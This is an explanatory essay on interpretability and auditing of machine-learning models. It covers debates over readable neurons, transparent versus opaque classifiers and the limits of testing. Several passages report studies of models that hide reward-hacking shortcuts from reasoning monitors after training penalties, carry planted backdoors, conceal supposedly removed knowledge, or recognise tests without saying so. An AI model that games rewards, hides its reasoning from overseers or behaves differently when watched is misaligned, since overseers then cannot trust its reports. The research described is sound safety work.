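By studying another circuit, researchers found an error before anyone had come across it. To estimate how deeply a list is nested, the network detects open brackets and averages over the preceding text. Two open brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100. The researchers inferred that a long list would make the network get the depth wrong, and it did. An auditor wants this kind of explanation because it identifies the faulty step and can be used to predict which new inputs will make it fail.

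The method requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and the models are far smaller than those in commercial use. It also does not help someone who has to examine a network that a bank has already trained in the usual way.

### "Already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that ordinary networks had never been so tangled. His 26,000-word essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, disputes evidence that he had helped to produce. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit in InceptionV1 that researchers used to introduce the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a feature for cars appeared to spread into several neurons for dogs, and the two had supposed that later neurons recombined it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination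 of dog neurons, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the right form.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, the neuron responds to a single feature, and "cat or car" was a poor description of it. One could test this by showing the network V shapes on other objects, and cats and cars drawn without the V.

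Most neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, which larger networks divided into specific cars. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated things together instead.

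This is good evidence that lack of room did not make the last layer unreadable. It is less useful for auditing the original, since the readable network is a different one. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were messy again. He followed the least readable neurons he could find through training and concluded that they had spread from what they first detected to related things, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Knowing this history makes the neuron intelligible, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

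For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. A neuron's output in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool he used looked only at the preceding text, so it reported unrelated jobs where the neuron was in fact predicting the word "boat". Judging by strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He asks readers to treat any such figure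 as a rough indication.

### Testing the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen groups for each token, and setting the others to zero, raised the model's loss on text by 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons have several distinct functions. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

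AI agents then investigated neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- From a description, another model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
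- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

These are much stricter tests than asking whether a description sounds right. It is especially hard to write a text that sets a new record using a wrong description. The 95% is less impressive than it looks because the contrast was with random text, which is easy to tell apart. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, then among 100,000 passages the judge would identify 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 4,995 false alarms. The repair test covers strong activations and one neuron at a time. Errors could accumulate if someone replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once.

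inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a person would take almost 4,800 hours to read the descriptions behind a single token. For Goodfire's own model, inneratom-ai also counted a group of neurons that is always active and that Goodfire had left alone. On that count, Goodfire had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

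Another objection concerns the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want explanations of neural networks mainly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and therefore asks for tests on nonsense text, attempts to trick the model and patterns the model can learn only from the prompt. An auditor has the same interest, because when a network errs on an unusual application, its neurons may be doing something they rarely do on ordinary text. A description based on a neuron's most frequent mode could omit the mode that caused the error.

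### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of a neuron in a language model cover when it fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what the neuron does when it fires. It adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to a running total that all later layers read. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into the words they make more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

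In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. But making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although most of the neurons involved were related to that fact.

Because of this last result, an auditor who hopes to trace an error by switching neurons off has to test them in groups. Removing one cause may change nothing, as with the network that learned the same prejudice from the records of two loan offices.

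The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used neurons for practical tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

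Shone and Dunlap also audited models that someone had finetuned (trained further) to have a hidden fault. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Others had become harmful in general after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind the new behaviour by comparing each neuron with its version before finetuning, and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. The neurons helped the auditor discover the hidden behaviours. Finetuning had largely reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful.

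They found a related fault in models whose trainers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and examining the neurons helped show how. Tests of the models' answers alone could easily have missed this.

These audits come nearer than any other work in the dispute to finding the cause of an error, but they have the advantages of access to the model from before the change and a change that is narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that simple comparisons of a model's activations before and after narrow finetuning reveal the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. These traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the finetuning data. Success on narrowly finetuned models may therefore be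 weak evidence that such audits can explain faults that arise in broad training.

OpenAI had both versions of GPT-4o when it withdrew the sycophantic update, so it could in principle have made this kind of comparison. If it had found a group of altered neurons for flattery, it would have known where the fault was, but not which change in training caused it.

### From a description to the cause of an error

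The best-known objections to Cammarata's essay came before the two technical publications in November, and *Media Monitor* reports three of them. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no significant change in the overall prospects of interpretability.

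Goodfire's later experiments weaken the objection that there is only a hunch. Potts's other point still holds, because a description of a neuron is only a small part of an explanation. In the two-neuron network, h₁ counts the late payments on record and h₂ responds only if both records show one. These descriptions are complete, but they do not show what the network is for. Its output weights are 1 and −2, so it flags files in which the records disagree. If the second weight were 2, a network with the same neurons would give its highest output when both records show a late payment.

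Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have a main job, while Hilton's 0.01% concerns how much of the model's working anyone can account for, so both can be right. Hilton's exact figure is hard to check without a unit for measuring understanding, but the general argument is sound. A model with a million well-described neurons still has an enormous number of combinations of active neurons, so a person who knew every description might be unable to predict its next answer. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much these combinations matter, and says that some readers have taken the claims too far.

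Nanda's reservation fits a position he took before the dispute. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, explains why the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses concrete problems and measures whether its methods help to solve them. By that standard, readable neurons should be judged on whether they outperform simpler tools, and on Shone and Dunlap's detection task trained classifiers usually still did better.

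An auditor can trace one error without understanding the whole network. Suppose the network rejects a creditworthy applicant, and the auditor finds an active neuron whose description is "once lived in a poor district". She can set the neuron to zero to see whether the decision changes, then check whether the neuron has the same effect on other applicants from such districts. If it does, she has found the part responsible and knows as much as the auditor of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's decision tree learned from the question about addresses. She could not do this if the neuron had no usable description, so Cammarata's claim matters to her even if Hilton is right about the network as a whole.

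She may also fail to explain the result. The relevant neurons may be among the 2–4% that nobody yet understands, or the applicant's file may activate one in an unusual mode. The computation may be spread across many neurons, as with facts. Even if a neuron is easy to interpret, the error may lie elsewhere, for example when the neuron responds correctly to a wrong address in the file.

### The reasoning that a model writes

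Many current language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without special tools. This reasoning is part of the computation, since the model takes each word it has written as input for the next. But it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what caused it. The researchers gave models a few worked examples of multiple-choice questions, rearranged so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often for new questions, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. Of 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the pattern. The researchers knew the cause of the errors because they had planted it. An auditor who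 had only the explanation would have looked for a mistake in the argument.

Models trained to reason at length were more open, but not reliably so. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model's statement that it used a hint is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of such a statement tells us very little about whether it used one.

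Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. On 13 October 2026, Google described a training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally extended to a model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is an unintended way of completing a task, not a pattern in the training data.) Google reports that the shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had improved. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

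Under the penalty, the model could score better either by avoiding the shortcut or by taking it and leaving it out of the reasoning. Training rewards both equally if the penalty depends only on what the model writes. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the second behaviour on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about them. Google cites its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

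The value of written reasoning to an auditor therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, which can't be seen in the reasoning. Two models could both write reasoning that mentions no shortcuts, one because it takes few and the other because training removed all mention of them. To tell them apart, the auditor has to compare the reasoning with what the model did, for instance by checking whether a program it wrote solves the task or merely passes the tests.

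A model's internal activity can also be put into words without relying on what the model itself writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text. More accurate rebuilding earns a higher reward, so, as with sparse autoencoders, training rewards preserving information but does not directly reward a true or readable description. The texts nevertheless became more informative during training, and the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods.

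In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it had interpreted the situation as a test, although it had not written this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents using the method did better than agents without it and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

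A model can detect that it is being tested without stating this in its written reasoning, which matters for every method that examines a model from outside. An auditor who sends a lender's model pairs of invented applications assumes that it treats them like real ones. If the model detects that they are invented and processes them more carefully, her results will be accurate only for the invented applications, and the written reasoning may give her no reason to suspect this.

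## Whether transparent models are less accurate

A bank could avoid many of these difficulties by using a classifier whose results its staff can retrace by hand. For noisy tables of data about people, such as loan records, small models often do about as well as large ones. The usual objection to small models, that high accuracy requires a complicated model, is true for images, sound and language.

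### Breiman's dilemma

Breiman (2001), a statistician who helped develop both decision trees and random forests, made the best-known statement of the objection in *Statistical Modeling*. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Random forests, in which perhaps 50 or 100 different trees vote on each case, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

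Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten datasets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. Six of the results, as percentages of test cases misclassified, were:

| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

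The gap in this table is smallest for diabetes, where even the forest misclassifies about one case in four. It is large for letters and digits, which a careful reader can nearly always identify.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman considered too few kinds of simple model. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses one question at a time without searching for the best overall tree. His other simple models were linear formulas, which, unlike additive models, cannot represent a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off.

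Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had raised a similar objection in his comment on Breiman's article. He reported that all the models he had fitted with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm.

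### The New York power grid

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, formed this view while working on New York's power grid. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' notes and cable records, some of which dated from the 1880s. She told Scallan (2026) in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* that her first attempt, which used a black-box method, was a disaster because it suggested repairs that made no sense. She then built very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped her find faults in the models and the data. After that, she said, the models were much more accurate than the black boxes had ever been.

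Her papers describe the gain more cautiously. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, and that the significant improvements came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data. A complex model would presumably have benefited from the corrected data too. The simple models' advantage was that engineers could read them and object to what they found, much as doctors objected to the asthma rule in the pneumonia study.

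Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as income or the number of missed payments. She cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, the black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models. Her own team submitted an additive model instead of a black box and won a prize.

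### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's explanation relies on an observation by Breiman. Suppose a linear formula predicts an outcome from five of 30 features. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and Breiman notes that many of the resulting formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Breiman saw it as a reason not to trust any one formula to show which features matter. Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

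The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error on the training data is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest error for that type. If the best decision tree misclassifies 20% of past borrowers and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains all trees that misclassify at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of that type that are in the set.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue that noise makes this ratio larger. Noise here means that the recorded features do not fully determine the outcome. For instance, two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses her job and defaults.

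Noise makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose model A misclassifies 10% of borrowers and model B 14%, and chance then reverses one outcome in five. Model A is now wrong about the 18% of borrowers it had classified correctly but whose outcomes changed, and the 8% it had misclassified and whose outcomes did not change. Its error is therefore 26%, and model B's is 28.4%. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of three points, the noise has brought model B into the Rashomon set. The typical chance variation in an error rate measured on 1,000 borrowers has also grown, from 0.9 points to 1.4.

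When data are noisy, chance affects the measured errors more, so a model that fits the training data well is more likely to perform poorly on new cases. Analysts who test on separate data notice this and switch to a simpler type of model, such as trees with fewer levels. Good models then make up a larger share of those available, because each extra level of questions adds far more bad trees than good ones. Semenova and colleagues found this pattern on 19 datasets. With a larger share of good models, an analyst may be able to find an even simpler one that is still accurate.

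In another experiment, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

### What the theorem assumes

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved a guarantee for simple models. Let L be the lowest error on new cases that any complex model can achieve. Assume that at least one of N simple models comes within γ of it. An analyst with n training cases picks the simple model with the lowest training error, E. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

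L − √((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / 2n) ≤ E ≤ L + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

This means the best simple model's training error will be close to the best complex model's error on new cases. The square-root terms allow for chance in which training cases were drawn, and they shrink as the number of cases grows. Suppose there are 10,000 past loans and 526 simple models, the best complex model is wrong on 20% of new cases, and γ is one percentage point. Then E is between 17.6% and 22.5% with at least 99% probability.

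Nobody can check directly whether a good simple model exists, because that depends on cases outside the data. To show how a large Rashomon set helps, the researchers imagine drawing 526 simple models at random from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, the chance of drawing at least one good model is 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or about 99.5%. If only 0.1% are good, the chance falls to about 41%.

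As the researchers say, this example is artificial. In practice, simple models resemble each other, so they can all fail on the same problem. For example, a tree with two levels of questions can flag exactly the files in which two records of late payment disagree, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can. A large Rashomon set therefore makes a search for simple models more promising, but does not guarantee that a particular type of transparent model will work.

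Another of their theorems drops the random draw. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. Simple models with nearly the same training loss then certainly exist, but the assumptions are close to the conclusion itself. The researchers admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify, and suggest comparing very different methods on the same data instead. If the methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth the effort to look for a simple model.

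The argument also depends on what the bank records. Breiman describes noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so a default that looks random in a table of ten features might be predictable from an applicant's complete bank transactions. With richer data, a complex model could gain an advantage it lacked before. More cases can also reveal an advantage, since they make small differences between models easier to detect.

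### Three rules and a score with more than 130 inputs

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in decisions on bail and parole. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
- The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences.
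- The person has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions of arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without checking them individually. It found the best list in under a minute.

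The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem, because COMPAS is opaque due to secrecy. Experts designed it without a standard machine-learning method, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. In this comparison, a long, secret questionnaire did no better than three public rules. Rudin also cites machine-learning studies in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

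The length of the questionnaire causes a separate problem. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the questionnaires would contain a mistake. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so its data would contain a mistake in about 3% of cases (1 − 0.99³). Rudin argues that such errors may make a complicated score less accurate in practice than in theory.

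Not every typing error changes a decision, though. A wrong entry among 130 may hardly change the score, while the rule list could easily reverse its prediction if a clerk typed 4 prior offences instead of 3. The risk of typing errors comes from the number of entries rather than from opacity, since a published scorecard with 130 entries would contain just as many. But a defendant who could read the scorecard would have a better chance of finding an error that changed the decision.

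### Comparisons across many datasets

Single examples may have been chosen because they were favourable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test. It covers nine transparent methods for predicting numbers, tested on 137 datasets, and seven for classification, tested on 79. All the datasets came from an existing public collection.

The methods differed clearly in accuracy when predicting numbers. Additive models built from many small trees, like those for the Christchurch earthquake, were the most accurate. Additive models whose curves are produced by small neural networks came next, along with symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula. Plain linear formulas were among the worst. This supports Rudin's complaint that Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow.

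For classification, the tree-based additive models had only a slight advantage and naive Bayes did poorly. The results of the other methods, including logistic regression and decision trees, overlapped so much that the researchers could not rank them reliably. A bank choosing among these methods by accuracy alone would have to try several on its own records.

The benchmark gives less support to Rudin's criticism of CART. One of the methods searches for the best small tree as a whole, as she recommends. Its trees were much smaller and easier to read than those from the ordinary step-by-step method, but the ordinary trees were slightly more accurate and trained about 100 times faster. The benchmark restricted both methods to shallow trees, however, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

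Billa and colleagues did not include any opaque models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy a bank loses by choosing a transparent one. They cite a narrower comparison by Kruschel and colleagues (2025), mostly of additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and transparency. The pneumonia study, in which an additive model slightly outperformed two methods that combine many decision trees, is also evidence against a trade-off.

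Even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a large lender. If an opaque model is half a percentage point more accurate, it makes 5,000 fewer mistakes per million applicants. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators could then see whether the opaque model has an advantage and decide whether it is worth the loss of transparency.

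### Where small models fall behind

In image recognition, transparent models are less accurate. In Breiman's test on handwritten digits, with 256 pixels per image, the single tree misclassified 17.1% of the images, the forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%. A pixel doesn't have a stable meaning as "missed payments" does, so a tree's test of whether a certain pixel is dark can have a different result if the writer places the same digit slightly further to the left.

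The effect of a word also depends on the words around it. In a film review, "good" is praise and "bad" is criticism, but "not good" is criticism and "not bad" is mild praise. As with the two records of late payment, no weighted sum of the single words can classify all four correctly. One could add each pair of words as a feature, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and many sentences depend on longer combinations. Sound recordings resemble images, since nobody can identify a spoken word from a single measurement of air pressure.

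Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since an image that contains a chair always contains a chair. Without noise, a complex model's extra precision improves its results, and fewer models perform about equally well. But a lack of noise does not by itself make a large model necessary. Bench-Capon's invented welfare benefit had no noise, and six conditions described it completely. Large networks have an advantage when the outcome is predictable from the recorded inputs and the rule connecting them is complicated.

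### Partly transparent networks

Some researchers try to make part of an image classifier readable. Rudin describes her group's networks, which classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. During training, the network selects prototypes for each species, such as a typical head or throat. For each prototype, it finds the most similar part of a new picture and multiplies the similarity by a weight. It then adds up the results to score each species. If the head matches a sparrow prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and the weight is 2, the match adds 1.8 to the sparrow score.

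The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, unlike a saliency map. An auditor investigating a wrong answer can see that the network matched the bird's throat with that of another species. But she cannot easily see why the two throats were rated similar, because ordinary network layers compute the similarity. The match may have depended on the colour of the feathers or only on the lighting.

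Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, but harder to train, because the techniques that make ordinary networks easy to train do not yet exist for them. OpenAI's language models with few connections had a clearer disadvantage, needing far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability.

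## Whether reliability requires transparency

Transparent models are less accurate on images, sound and language, so the practical choice there is often between an opaque model and none. A hospital that wants a computer to read chest X-rays has to decide whether it can rely on a network whose results nobody can retrace. A model is reliable if its errors are acceptably rare in the hospital's work, including on kinds of cases its developers never saw.

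According to one argument, the hospital cannot know this in advance. The engineers whom Nusser described had something like it in mind when they distrusted networks that did well on all the available data. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Tests cover only a sample of the possible cases.
2. In use, the model meets cases unlike the sample.
3. Only knowledge of how the model's results arise can tell anyone which new cases it will get wrong.
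4. Nobody has this knowledge of an opaque model.

If all four are true, nobody can establish before use that an opaque model is reliable, though it may still be. A network could read X-rays for 20 years without a serious mistake, even though nobody had good grounds at the start for promising that it would.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of cases and that the hospital picks n test cases independently and at random. The chance that the model passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

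(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most 0.1% of such cases. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

For many purposes, it is enough to measure a classifier's error rate on a random sample. A bank doesn't expect a flawless classifier, and if its model misclassifies 20% of 10,000 randomly chosen past loans, the true error rate for such loans is very probably within 0.8 percentage points of 20%. The bank can compare this figure with its loan officers' error rate without understanding how the model or the officers reach their decisions.

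Sampling is impractical for establishing reliability when errors have to be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs such as those that control aircraft, for which engineers may want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take 34 years.

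Engineers had hoped to avoid lengthy testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail on the same case only once in ten billion. But in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as the engineers had hoped to avoid.

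All this concerned ordinary software, which programmers had written line by line and could read, so the limits of sampling apply to transparent and opaque systems alike. A readable program has an advantage only if someone can use its text to draw conclusions about untested cases.

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every permitted input. Muehlhauser's survey for MIRI lists flight controls, pacemakers and railway systems among its uses, and notes that it is best known for checking computer chips, where one faulty division circuit had cost Intel $500 million. Proofs take a lot of work, though. In IBM's transaction software CICS, a frequently cited success, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. The survey also quotes the computer scientist John Fox's warning that a proof is only as good as the specifier's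 ability to foresee the conditions of use.

It is sometimes possible to prove how a model will behave without being able to interpret it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 small networks, each with 300 intermediate neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It proved, for instance, how certain networks would respond to any distant and much slower aircraft, although nobody had worked out what the neurons represented. It also found a case in which one network violated a required property.

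This is a counterexample to the claim that people must understand a model to know how it will treat new cases. However, it covers a narrow kind of problem. These networks receive five numbers, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write a formula for "distant and much slower". Nobody can write one for "an X-ray that shows pneumonia", which is largely why a hospital would need the network.

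### Cases unlike the tests

The rule of three holds only for cases from the same source as the tests. Suppose that the network passed 3,000 tests at one hospital, but after a new clinic opens, 5% of the X-rays the network classifies come from a portable scanner, and it gets half of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then at least 2.5%, which is 25 times the limit that the tests supported for the original X-rays.

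Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented such a failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. A network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

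A network can score well on the combined data by recognising which hospital an image came from. The researchers calculated that ranking all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients would give an AUC of 0.861, and they showed that a network could identify the source almost perfectly. This shortcut stops working when all the patients come from one new hospital.

During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, often taking the images of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that such networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same collections but much worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps and artificially altered images indicated that the networks relied partly on features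 outside the lungs, such as text markings and the position of the shoulders.

A model may also fail in new conditions without having learned an obvious shortcut. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of networks that differed only in the random seed. The networks in a set scored almost equally on ordinary test data, but their accuracy differed much more on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform about equally on the ordinary test but behave differently in use. These networks are all in the same Rashomon set, and the developer has picked one of them by chance.

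Underspecification affects short formulas too, such as the logistic regressions that divide the weight differently between two identical records of late payment. An auditor can tell from those weights which version will fail if the credit agency's feed breaks, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had to run each network on the new kind of image to find out which would fail.

However, Zech and colleagues discovered the problem by testing at another hospital, not by reading the weights. Someone could therefore accept that conditions in use differ from those in the tests and conclude that developers need more varied tests. A company can also limit use to conditions close to those it tested. Waymo, whose driverless taxis use neural networks, first deployed its cars with safety drivers in marked-off suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads form a grid and the weather is usually sunny. Skorburg (2026), in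 *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

That record is good evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Waymo's total is close to that, so even a record without deaths would barely have been enough to show this, and only for the kinds of roads and weather in which the cars drove.

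Large language models pose a further difficulty, because they can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and another model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the internal evidence linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%.

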